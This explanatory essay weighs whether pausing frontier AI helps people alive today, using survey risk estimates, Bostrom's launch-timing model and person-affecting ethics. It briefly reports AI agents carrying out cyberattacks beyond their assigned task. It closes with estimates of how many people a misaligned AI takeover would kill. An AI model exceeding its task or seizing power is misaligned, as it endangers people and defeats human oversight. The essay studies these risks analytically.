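# Whether pausing frontier AI serves people alive today

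## Two ways AI policy could cost people their lives

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work to build their successors. A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt or delay in developing or deploying these systems. People who call for a pause mostly fear that companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that it will then kill everyone. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the writing on this danger gives great weight to future generations, who would never be born if humanity died out. The narrower question here is whether a pause is good for people alive now.

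People alive today could die because frontier AI development is paused or because it isn't. If superintelligence would bring cures for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and perhaps aging, a pause would delay those cures, and some people would die before they arrived. Without a pause, superintelligence could arrive before it is safe and kill everyone, including those same people.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He was answering, among others, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, within a few decades. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is almost certain to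 kill everyone, and on that view a ban protects the people Bostrom wants to save. The two sides would therefore still disagree even if both considered only people alive today.

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day of disease, aging and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive. The total includes deaths from car crashes, murders and wars, so it overstates how many deaths better medicine alone could prevent. For a long delay, though, 0.75% is too low an annual death rate for people alive today, because no newborns join that group and the share who die each year will rise as its members age.

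A one-in-ten chance that superintelligence kills everyone amounts to 820 million expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people), about as many as 13 years of ordinary mortality at today's rate. By this crude arithmetic, a one-year pause would save far more lives than it lost if it removed the whole danger, but would save none if it left the danger unchanged. Any real pause falls somewhere in between, so its value depends on how large the risk is and how much of it waiting would remove.

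### What researchers think the risk is

The best-known estimates come from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest round dates from December 2024 but was published only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included answers from 1,580 people.

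AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, but answers varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania gives 1% as the 25th percentile and 25% as the 75th, and he takes this to mean that the field cannot agree on anything.

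*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that answers to the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 round. The median then doubled to 10%, but the mean barely moved. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion near the middle of the group could move the median that far.

A decision about pausing depends on a different quantity, the launch risk, which is the probability that deploying superintelligence at a given date kills everyone, or more generally the expected share of people it kills. The AI Impacts question also covers disempowerment, which might leave people alive, so the answers may overstate the launch risk. But they may also understate it, because the question doesn't assume that anyone ever builds superintelligence. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is unlikely would give a low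 answer, even if she thinks launching it would be a catastrophe. Respondents may also have assumed that governments would step in, in which case their answers already include some of the benefit of a pause.

Another question in the 2023 survey is closer to launch risk because it asked respondents to assume that AI able to outperform humans at every task already existed. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the survey that this share ranged from 38% to 51% across the various wordings.

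The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team drew its names. Some of these researchers have given their own figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate is useful because it specifies both death and a date. In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* adds that Palisade calls its sample unrepresentative because it found people through its own contacts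 and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

Another 10% estimate covers disasters far smaller than extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* says that more than 270 experts, in a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, put the chance at 10% that AI will cause over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years unless developers add safeguards. A million deaths would be terrible, but about as many people die worldwide every six days, and a purely financial disaster would also count.

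Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a person can think extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about disinformation from day to day.

For a rough calculation, 10% is a defensible starting figure, with 1% and 25% both well within the range of informed opinion. These are guesses about an unprecedented event, and the AI Impacts answers predate all the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

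### How long a pause, and at what stage

Proposed pauses differ in length by a factor of a thousand or more. The shortest are halts of a few weeks at one company, like those AI companies carried out in 2026. If a three-week halt delayed superintelligence by a full three weeks, about 3.6 million people would die in that time at today's rate. A delay that long is doubtful while competitors carry on.

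Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in the incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

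Amodei's "pacing" would slow AI progress without stopping training. He wants outside evaluators to have lasting, employee-like access to each frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally coordination between governments worldwide. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown does not give it the lead. In the terms used above, this is a delay, which would last one to two years if it works. At today's death rate, 62 to 124 million people would die in that time.

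Amodei followed the essay in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation. In it he rejects the view of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster, and holds that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. If the risk were fixed, pausing would gain nothing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work will make the risks very small.

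Other proposals would end the pause when a condition is met, instead of on a set date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposes seeking a consensus on what would be enough for development to continue, and suggests starting with a survey of experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising ways to address them. Such a pause could last two years or thirty, depending on how hard the safety problem turns out to be. The paper also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace when they spoke at the 2026 World Economic Forum, but that both doubted an international agreement was achievable.

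Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest, wanting nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms under a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. Most people alive today would die before such a delay ended, so for them it would have the same effect as a permanent ban.

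The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Amodei would slow development before the most dangerous capabilities exist. Bostrom's calculations often favour developing the capability quickly, then waiting briefly before full deployment. Waiting at that stage lets safety researchers study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors, but by then a company already has a system capable of great harm and has to keep control of it.

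AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if global development went faster over the next five years, 34% if it went slower, and 29% if it kept its current speed. Opinion may have shifted since. In a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026, nearly 40% wanted the most advanced AI slowed (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same poll, with the figure also counting researchers who wanted to stop altogether. A poll of 103 people is also too small to establish a trend.

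### The argument against pausing

The case that a pause would harm people alive today rests on five premises.

1. Only people alive now count. Lives that have not yet begun carry no weight in the decision.
2. Advanced AI would save many of these people from dying of disease and aging.
3. A pause would delay that rescue, and some of them would die in the meantime.
4. A pause would lower the launch risk by too little to make up for those deaths.
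5. It makes sense to add up gains and losses across people and across years of life, so that a large enough gain to some outweighs a loss to others.

If all five hold, a pause does people alive today more harm than good. Bostrom's paper comes closest to this argument, but he qualifies it more. He treats the standpoint of existing people as one of several and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also doesn't oppose every pause, since in his models the best choice is often to wait, though seldom for decades.

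Defenders of a pause can reject different parts of the argument against it. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in our decisions, refuse to count only people alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that superintelligence would save anyone, since they expect it to kill everyone first. Amodei accepts much more of the argument. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he knows the harm a delay can do because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Yet he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He therefore disagrees with the argument about how much a given amount of time would improve safety.

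The claim that a pause would delay cures is also open to question. Companies could stop training larger models while doctors and biologists kept using existing ones, and some cures would still arrive during the pause.

Adding up the gains and losses across the whole population could favour launching AI now even if a great many people would, for their own sake, rather wait, and no forecast about AI would settle that conflict. A healthy 20-year-old who accepts a 10% risk of dying from the launch is risking about sixty years of life that she would probably have had anyway, while a 90-year-old is risking very few and will soon die without new medicine.

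## What it means to count only people alive today

In the first premise of the argument against pausing, only people alive now count. Philosophers call this a person-affecting standard. The alternative is an impersonal standard, under which we judge a choice by the total good it leads to, including the lives of all possible future people.

Suppose a government has to choose between policies A and B. Under the person-affecting standard, it estimates how well each living person would fare under each policy and adds up the differences. Policy A is better if

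Σ [wᵢ(A) − wᵢ(B)] > 0,

where wᵢ is the expected welfare of person i over the rest of her life and the sum runs over the 8.2 billion people now alive. Under the impersonal standard, the government totals the welfare of everyone who would ever live under A, does the same for B, and picks the larger total. The two totals may include entirely different people.

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom measures welfare in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). QALYs weight each year of life by how good it is to live, so a year of severe pain counts for less than a year of good health.

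The person-affecting standard differs from selfishness because it counts a person's own life no more than a stranger's. A selfish 90-year-old would want superintelligence at once if it gave her any chance of survival, whatever the danger to everyone else. The person-affecting standard may favor waiting, even if she would die as a result, if the delay would save enough younger people.

A standard that counts only people alive today can still give weight to the distant future. If superintelligence cured aging, some of these people might live for a thousand years, and everything that happened to them in that time would count. Conversely, someone can accept the impersonal standard and still reject longtermism, for instance because she thinks nobody today can predictably change the far future.

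### Children born during a pause

The narrowest version of the standard counts only people alive when the decision is made. A wider version adds people who will exist whatever we choose, but for a decision as large as pausing AI, that adds almost nobody. A pause would change the jobs, moves and daily plans of billions of people, so couples would conceive at different times and have different children. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that when an action significantly affects the future, there are typically no future people who would exist whether or not it was taken. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs, which already exist and may become persons.

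More than 100 million babies are born each year, so by the end of a ten-year pause there would be over a billion children who don't exist today. If a launch at that point carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, it would kill over 100 million of these children in expectation, and neither version would include their deaths.

Counting only people alive today means ignoring the deaths of children born during a pause, which is hard to accept even for people who see no duty to create new lives. Killing a five-year-old wrongs her however she came to be born, even though declining to have a child wrongs nobody. One could therefore count people from the moment they exist. Children born during the pause would then count both for and against pausing, because they could die in a failed AI launch or gain very long lives from a successful one.

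Counting only people alive when a decision is made also makes plans unstable. A government planning today would ignore children born in the next ten years, but a government using the same rule ten years later would count them. Because children rarely die of disease, waiting is less risky for them, so the later government would tend to prefer a later launch than its predecessor had planned.

### Why the impersonal standard favours safety over speed

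In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. Together, the stars could therefore power about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, or 10²⁹ for each second of delay. If only biological humans count, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

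Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although they seem to favor the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so he values a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk at more than ten million years of delay. By this reasoning, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in a hundred million.

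Bostrom reaches a different conclusion in the same essay when he takes the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see humanity spread through space, extinction would take from each person the rest of an ordinary life, perhaps 40 years on average. He calls that a large disaster, but roughly on the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't override everything else.

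He then adds, anticipating his 2026 paper, that some people alive today might live long enough to share in that future if medicine learned to halt aging in time. He thinks it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%, because technology forecasts have such a poor record. If living for billions of years is vastly better than living for eighty, even a 1% chance is worth a great deal. Someone who cares about existing people must then try both to keep humanity from destroying itself and to bring the new medicine soon enough for them to benefit. She has to weigh deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe, whereas a utilitarian who counts all future people should always choose safety over speed when they conflict.

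### If AI inherited the future

Many people who want to delay AI rely on the astronomical argument. They argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, that a delay would give researchers time to make one less likely, and that even a small reduction in that risk outweighs whatever people alive today would lose from the delay.

This reasoning works well for an asteroid, which would leave no civilization behind. But a superintelligence that killed everyone would survive and might settle the galaxy. If AIs can have lives worth living, they could fill the universe instead of us, and someone who cares only about total welfare would have no obvious reason to object. Bostrom himself defined existential risk by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that covers AIs.

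On this view, the usual case for delay depends on preferring human descendants to artificial ones, and utilitarians, who claim to be impartial, would have to justify that preference. Without it, the case rests on harm to people alive today. Being killed by an AI would be terrible for them, but so would dying of cancer during a delay.

Defenders of delay can reasonably reply that nobody knows whether AIs would be conscious, and that if they weren't, a galaxy full of them might contain no welfare at all. Even conscious AIs might want things with nothing good about them. An AI that killed eight billion people to get its way would be unlikely to build a happy civilization.

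An AI future could also be better than a human one, since AIs might turn out happier or kinder than we are. But the astronomical argument fails only if an AI future is worth about as much as a human one, or more. If it were worth half as much in expectation, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify up to five million years of delay instead of ten million, which is still far longer than any pause anyone has proposed.

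Another, simpler reply is to admit the preference. Many people want humanity to continue and don't regard AIs as adequate replacements. They aren't being impartial, but neither are parents who care more about their own children than about other people's, and few of us think parents should stop. People alive today hold this preference, so even someone who gives no weight to future generations may have to take it into account.

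### What living people want besides more life

A count of QALYs leaves out much of what living people care about. Parents want their children to flourish after they themselves die. Many people would be dismayed to learn that humanity would end the day after their death, even though this wouldn't shorten their lives. Some want to live in a world they can understand. Superintelligence might make that harder, though it might also explain the world better than anyone can today.

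Critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper objected that people alive today can want the world to go on. The objection is powerful because it doesn't require counting future people. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but he expects concern for children and grandchildren to roughly cancel out concern for parents and grandparents, whereas nothing similar offsets a wish for the world to go on.

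An imaginary case shows the difference between wanting humanity to continue and wanting to live longer. Suppose a virus painlessly made everyone on Earth infertile, but everyone alive still enjoyed a long and happy life, with machines to care for the last old people. Humanity would die out in a little over a century, but nobody alive today would lose any QALYs. A government that counted only those QALYs would be indifferent to the virus, and would release it deliberately if doing so cured one person's headache.

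Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about why. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from being extinct, the condition that follows. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On a further-loss view, humanity's absence afterwards is an additional loss.

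The two views differ on whether extinction is bad when no one dies early. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, who defended a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, saw nothing bad in extinction if everyone freely chose to be childless.

But nobody chooses the virus, and it would stop many people from having children they want. Torres also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who would accept a principle that permits extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive today. The virus would have many such effects, so someone who treats the desire for children as an interest in its own right can condemn it without giving any weight to the unborn. That person would still have no objection to an extinction that every living person welcomed, which Sidgwick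 would consider a serious defect in their view.

### How bad people think extinction is

The weight we should give living people's wishes about the future depends partly on how strong those wishes are. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone.

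Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as worse, and one that kills everyone as worst. They then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100%. Far more people die in the first step, so choosing the second means treating extinction as uniquely bad because it ends humanity's future.

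Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers tested all five versions on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, but only the original and good-future versions on 196 Oxford students and 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk.

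Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

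The low figures in the first row support the person-affecting standard less than they seem to. With today's population, the first step kills about 6.6 billion people and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who thought losing humanity's future was as bad as four billion further deaths would still call the first step worse. A participant could therefore care a great deal about the future and still give the same answer as the majority.

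The sterilization version is close to the infertility virus. In Britain twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad in this version as in the original. The difference in America was in the same direction but just missed statistical significance. In both countries more than four in five participants ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. Some may have been thinking of the distress of childless couples rather than humanity's future, and the experiment can't separate these two concerns.

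Describing a very good future had the largest effect. People who favour an early launch often do so because they expect superintelligence to bring such a future. If they are right, most people would think that extinction would mean losing more than the lives of those killed.

Schubert and colleagues warn that their participants may not have given considered views. People often seemed to overlook the long term until prompted to think about it, and those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

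*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer surveys in the United States and China. In each sample, 66% to 70% of people said extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. Americans on average considered it bad even if it involved no suffering. Their strongest reasons included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, neither of which a QALY count would measure.

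Yet they didn't put preventing extinction above everything else. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments, but when a different sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average and healthcare came first. The median American participant thought extinction would need to be 30% likely this century before it deserved top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. People want humanity to survive, but many want better medicine more urgently, and a pause might delay it.

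### Whether anyone governs this way

Critics of the 2026 paper also objected that no government treats people who don't exist yet as worthless. States plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries and set climate policy decades ahead. Almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if she expected to die long before its worst effects.

Defenders of the person-affecting standard reply that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on nuclear waste and the climate, and leave large debts to the next generation. People also seem to favour those alive today in their private choices. Birth rates have fallen across much of the world, and greenhouse gas emissions keep rising because people want cheap energy.

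This is good evidence that people give the future less weight than the present, but it doesn't show that they give it none. Falling birth rates are especially weak evidence, because a couple who stop at one child aren't deciding whether humanity survives. Other people will go on having children. Spending is also hard to interpret, because protection from extinction benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it. Schubert and colleagues mention the argument that people therefore underinvest in it, and people may do so even if they care a great deal about the future.

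Even a small weight on each future person can also add up to a large total, because there could be so many of them. If a government gave each one a thousandth of the weight of a living person, ten trillion future people would still outweigh everyone alive today. Critics of the person-affecting standard can say that our actual concern for the future, however modest, is enough to make extinction uniquely bad. The standard's defenders think that any theory on which eight billion living people count for almost nothing is mistaken.

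The person-affecting standard has its own embarrassing implication when we apply it to our ancestors. Suppose people in 1400 had an average of 30 years left to live, and someone offered them a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone a thousand years and a 95% chance of killing them all. Drinking it would raise their expected remaining lifespan from 30 years to 50. If only their own life-years counted, they should have drunk it, even though almost certainly none of us would then exist.

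Nobody in 1400 had such a potion, and the standard wouldn't have justified trusting an alchemist's fake. Most people would also refuse those odds for their own sake, because they don't value a thousand years thirty times as much as the few decades they already expect. These points only soften the objection, because if the potion had worked half the time, many might have accepted the risk for themselves, and a calculation limited to their interests would still have left out everyone who came after them.

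Bostrom examined the person-affecting standard on its own because the full problem is too complicated for a single paper. He never offered it as the whole of ethics. Philosophers often work out what one moral view implies, and Bostrom did the same for the impersonal view in 2003.

Bostrom's critics fairly object, though, that he offers his surgery analogy without qualification. The analogy suits each person alive today but not humanity as a whole, which can go on long after everyone now alive has died.

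If the person-affecting standard is only part of the right view, we need some way to combine it with the rest. One method is to multiply each view's stakes by our confidence in it. But the number of possible future people is so large that their interests would determine the answer even for someone 99% confident that only existing people count. Another method is to imagine a "moral parliament", where each view gets seats in proportion to our confidence in it and the delegates bargain. Delegates for people alive today might agree to a pause of a year or two in exchange for a large increase in medical research during the pause.

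### Counting preferences as well as welfare

Even someone who gives no weight to future people can count everything living people want, including what they want to happen after they die. Extinction is then worse than the loss of their lives alone, because it also frustrates their hopes for the future.

We can count those hopes only if we accept that an event can be bad for someone who is no longer there to experience it. If welfare consists only of experiences, nobody would be left to suffer from humanity's absence. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that our power to affect the well-being of past people may be small or zero, depending on what we take well-being to be.

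Suppose the average person has 40 years left and would give up two of them to ensure that humanity continued after her death. Her loss from extinction would then be equivalent to 42 years instead of 40, an increase of 5%. If she would give up ten years, the increase would be 25%. Even if she would give up all 40, the loss would only double. Under the impersonal standard, the loss can be trillions of times larger.

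Each person's preferences would also count equally. The preferences of a longtermist who cares only about the next million years would count as much as those of a neighbour who wants only for her mother to recover from Alzheimer's. A wish that one's living children survive would add less than it seems to, because those children already count in their own right. Hopes for grandchildren who don't yet exist would add more, because a QALY count leaves those grandchildren out.

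How much concern for humanity's future strengthens the case for a pause depends on how much longer a successful launch would let people live. Ten years is a quarter of an ordinary remaining lifetime of 40 years, but one percent of a thousand-year life. Someone willing to give up at most ten years of life for humanity's future might still accept a substantial launch risk for a chance to live a thousand years. If superintelligence would add only a few decades, the same concern would weigh much more heavily in favor of waiting.

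## Building superintelligence now or never

How long people would live after a successful launch also largely decides the result of Bostrom's simplest model, which has only two options. Humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never launches it. The average person alive today has 40 years left without it. With it, she has 1,400 years if the launch succeeds and none if it fails. Launching therefore raises her life expectancy if

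(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

where P is the launch risk. This holds whenever P is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. He bases the 1,400 years on the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries. Between 0.05% and 0.08% of them die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone at that level of risk permanently. When the yearly risk of death never changes, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. Half of all people would die within about 970 years, and one in seven would live past 2,800.

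Some readers of Bostrom's paper called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, but he considers it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. In this model, the number hardly matters once it is large. A life expectancy of 400 years would put the limit on P at 90%, and a million years would put it above 99.99%. The limit falls steeply only when the gain is small. If superintelligence added just 20 years, giving people 60 years instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if P were below 33%.

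The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Background mortality, m0, is the yearly chance of death without superintelligence, and post-launch mortality, m1, is the yearly chance of death after a successful launch. Here m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. (An m0 of 2.5% is more than three times the share of people who die each year today, but only the average of 40 years matters in this model.) If q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch, a person can expect q0/m0 QALYs without superintelligence and (1 − P) × q1/m1 with it. Launching is better if

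P < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Highest launch risk at which launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy:

| Quality of a year after launch, compared with now | 1,400 years after launch | 60 years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Few researchers put the risk anywhere near 97%, and at lower risks a smaller gain in lifespan would justify launching. A launch with risk P breaks even if success raises people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 40/(1 − P) years. The required gain is a little over four years at a risk of 10%, about 13 years at 25%, and 40 years at 50%. Someone who accepts the model's assumptions and puts the risk at 10% should therefore prefer launching now to never launching, even if she expects only modest medical progress from AI.

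The model also assumes that everyone would get the new medicine. If only one person in ten did, and the rest lived as long as they would have anyway, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. If one in a hundred did, the limit would be about 25%. The limit falls because everyone would share the danger while most people would gain nothing. Progress without superintelligence would also lower the limit, because people would have more to lose. If ordinary research gave people 200 years, the limit would be 86%.

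### Surgery or Russian roulette

Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in six chambers has a 17% chance of dying. Surviving adds nothing to the life expectancy she had before playing, so the highest risk she should accept is zero.

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, a patient with advanced heart disease expects to live several more months. A bypass operation might kill her, but if it works she will live for many years. Suppose she has six months left without the operation and 17.5 years if it succeeds. The operation raises her life expectancy as long as the risk of dying from it is below 97%. This is the same limit as in Bostrom's model, because in both cases success makes the remaining life 35 times as long.

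Surgery is the better comparison if a successful launch would add decades or centuries to people's lives, because roulette leaves out that benefit. But the heart patient loses only a few months if the operation fails, while the average person loses 40 years if the launch fails. Many people would accept a high risk to live 17 years instead of six months but refuse the same risk to live 1,400 years instead of 40. Whether they would be right depends on how much the later centuries are worth to them.

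A surgeon can also tell a patient how earlier patients fared, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. The patient decides for herself, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for saying nothing about consent. He grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes a step as momentous as building superintelligence. He also doubts that people would consent. If they were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects that most would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1%. He would accept some paternalism, but not exposing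 people to a huge risk of death based on a calculation that they would gain from it.

This is Häggström's guess about public opinion, and he cites no survey. People who scoff at living to 1,000 might answer differently if asked about curing their own cancer. His point about consent doesn't depend on the guess, though, because people have a claim to be asked even if most of them would say yes.

Bostrom replied to a similar objection from a reader of his paper that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still analyze the trade-offs to help her choose. That is a good defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result. A surgeon who knows that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still can't perform it against her will. Even the majority vote that Häggström wants would fall short of this medical standard, since people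 who voted no would undergo the operation too.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of writing himself a "deniability clause" by limiting the paper to people alive today, which lets him disown any reckless conclusion as merely what one moral view implies. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy. But he also sums it up as advice to move quickly towards advanced AI and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it, so Häggström understandably reads the paper as a recommendation.

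### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom notes in a footnote that launch risk can also mean the expected share of people killed. One reader of the paper thought this footnote undid much of the argument.

The reader compared two bargains. In the first, superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life. In the second, it is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 more years. Average remaining life expectancy is 42 years in both, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so both bargains pass the test. But the second would kill almost eight billion people so that about 250 million could live much longer, and nearly everyone would find that horrifying.

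The reader then argued that the first bargain is worse than the second. After the second, the survivors could have children and rebuild, but after the first, most likely nobody would be left. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future and rejects the second bargain should therefore reject the first. The objection also applies at launch risks well below 97%. At a risk of 10%, the matching bargain would certainly kill 820 million people to extend the lives of the other 7.4 billion, and most of us would refuse that too.

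Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. He did not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the gains and losses fall on different people, and the possibility that each extra year is worth less than the one before. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. The second bargain would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

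He is right about what the model shows. His distinction between killing people and allowing progress is less convincing when applied to a company that knows the odds and launches anyway, because the company does more than allow progress. The 97% figure also establishes little, because even on the model's own terms, launching and never launching are equally good on average at that limit. Someone defending a launch at a 10% risk has a much stronger case, but still has to explain why a better average outcome justifies imposing that risk on people who would refuse it.

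### How many people an AI takeover would kill

A misaligned AI might seize power without killing everyone. Bostrom therefore says that the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. If the only way a launch can go wrong is an AI takeover, then

P = T × D,

where T is the chance of a takeover and D is the expected share of people who die if one happens.

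Ryan Greenblatt estimated D in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and guesses that it would kill about 50% of living people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction.

Greenblatt thinks the greatest danger is that the AIs would expand industry so fast that they made Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping humans alive would probably slow this expansion by less than a month and require the AIs to give up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even a tiny amount might therefore spare them. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs would have at least this much motivation at about 85%, and the chance that it would then be too weak to save people at about 20%. Together these give a chance of about 70%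 that the AIs would have a small motive to spare people and that it would be enough.

After some adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction. He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5 for killing during the takeover, when wiping out potential opponents might help the AIs win. This brings the chance of extinction to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll across all cases is about half of everyone alive.

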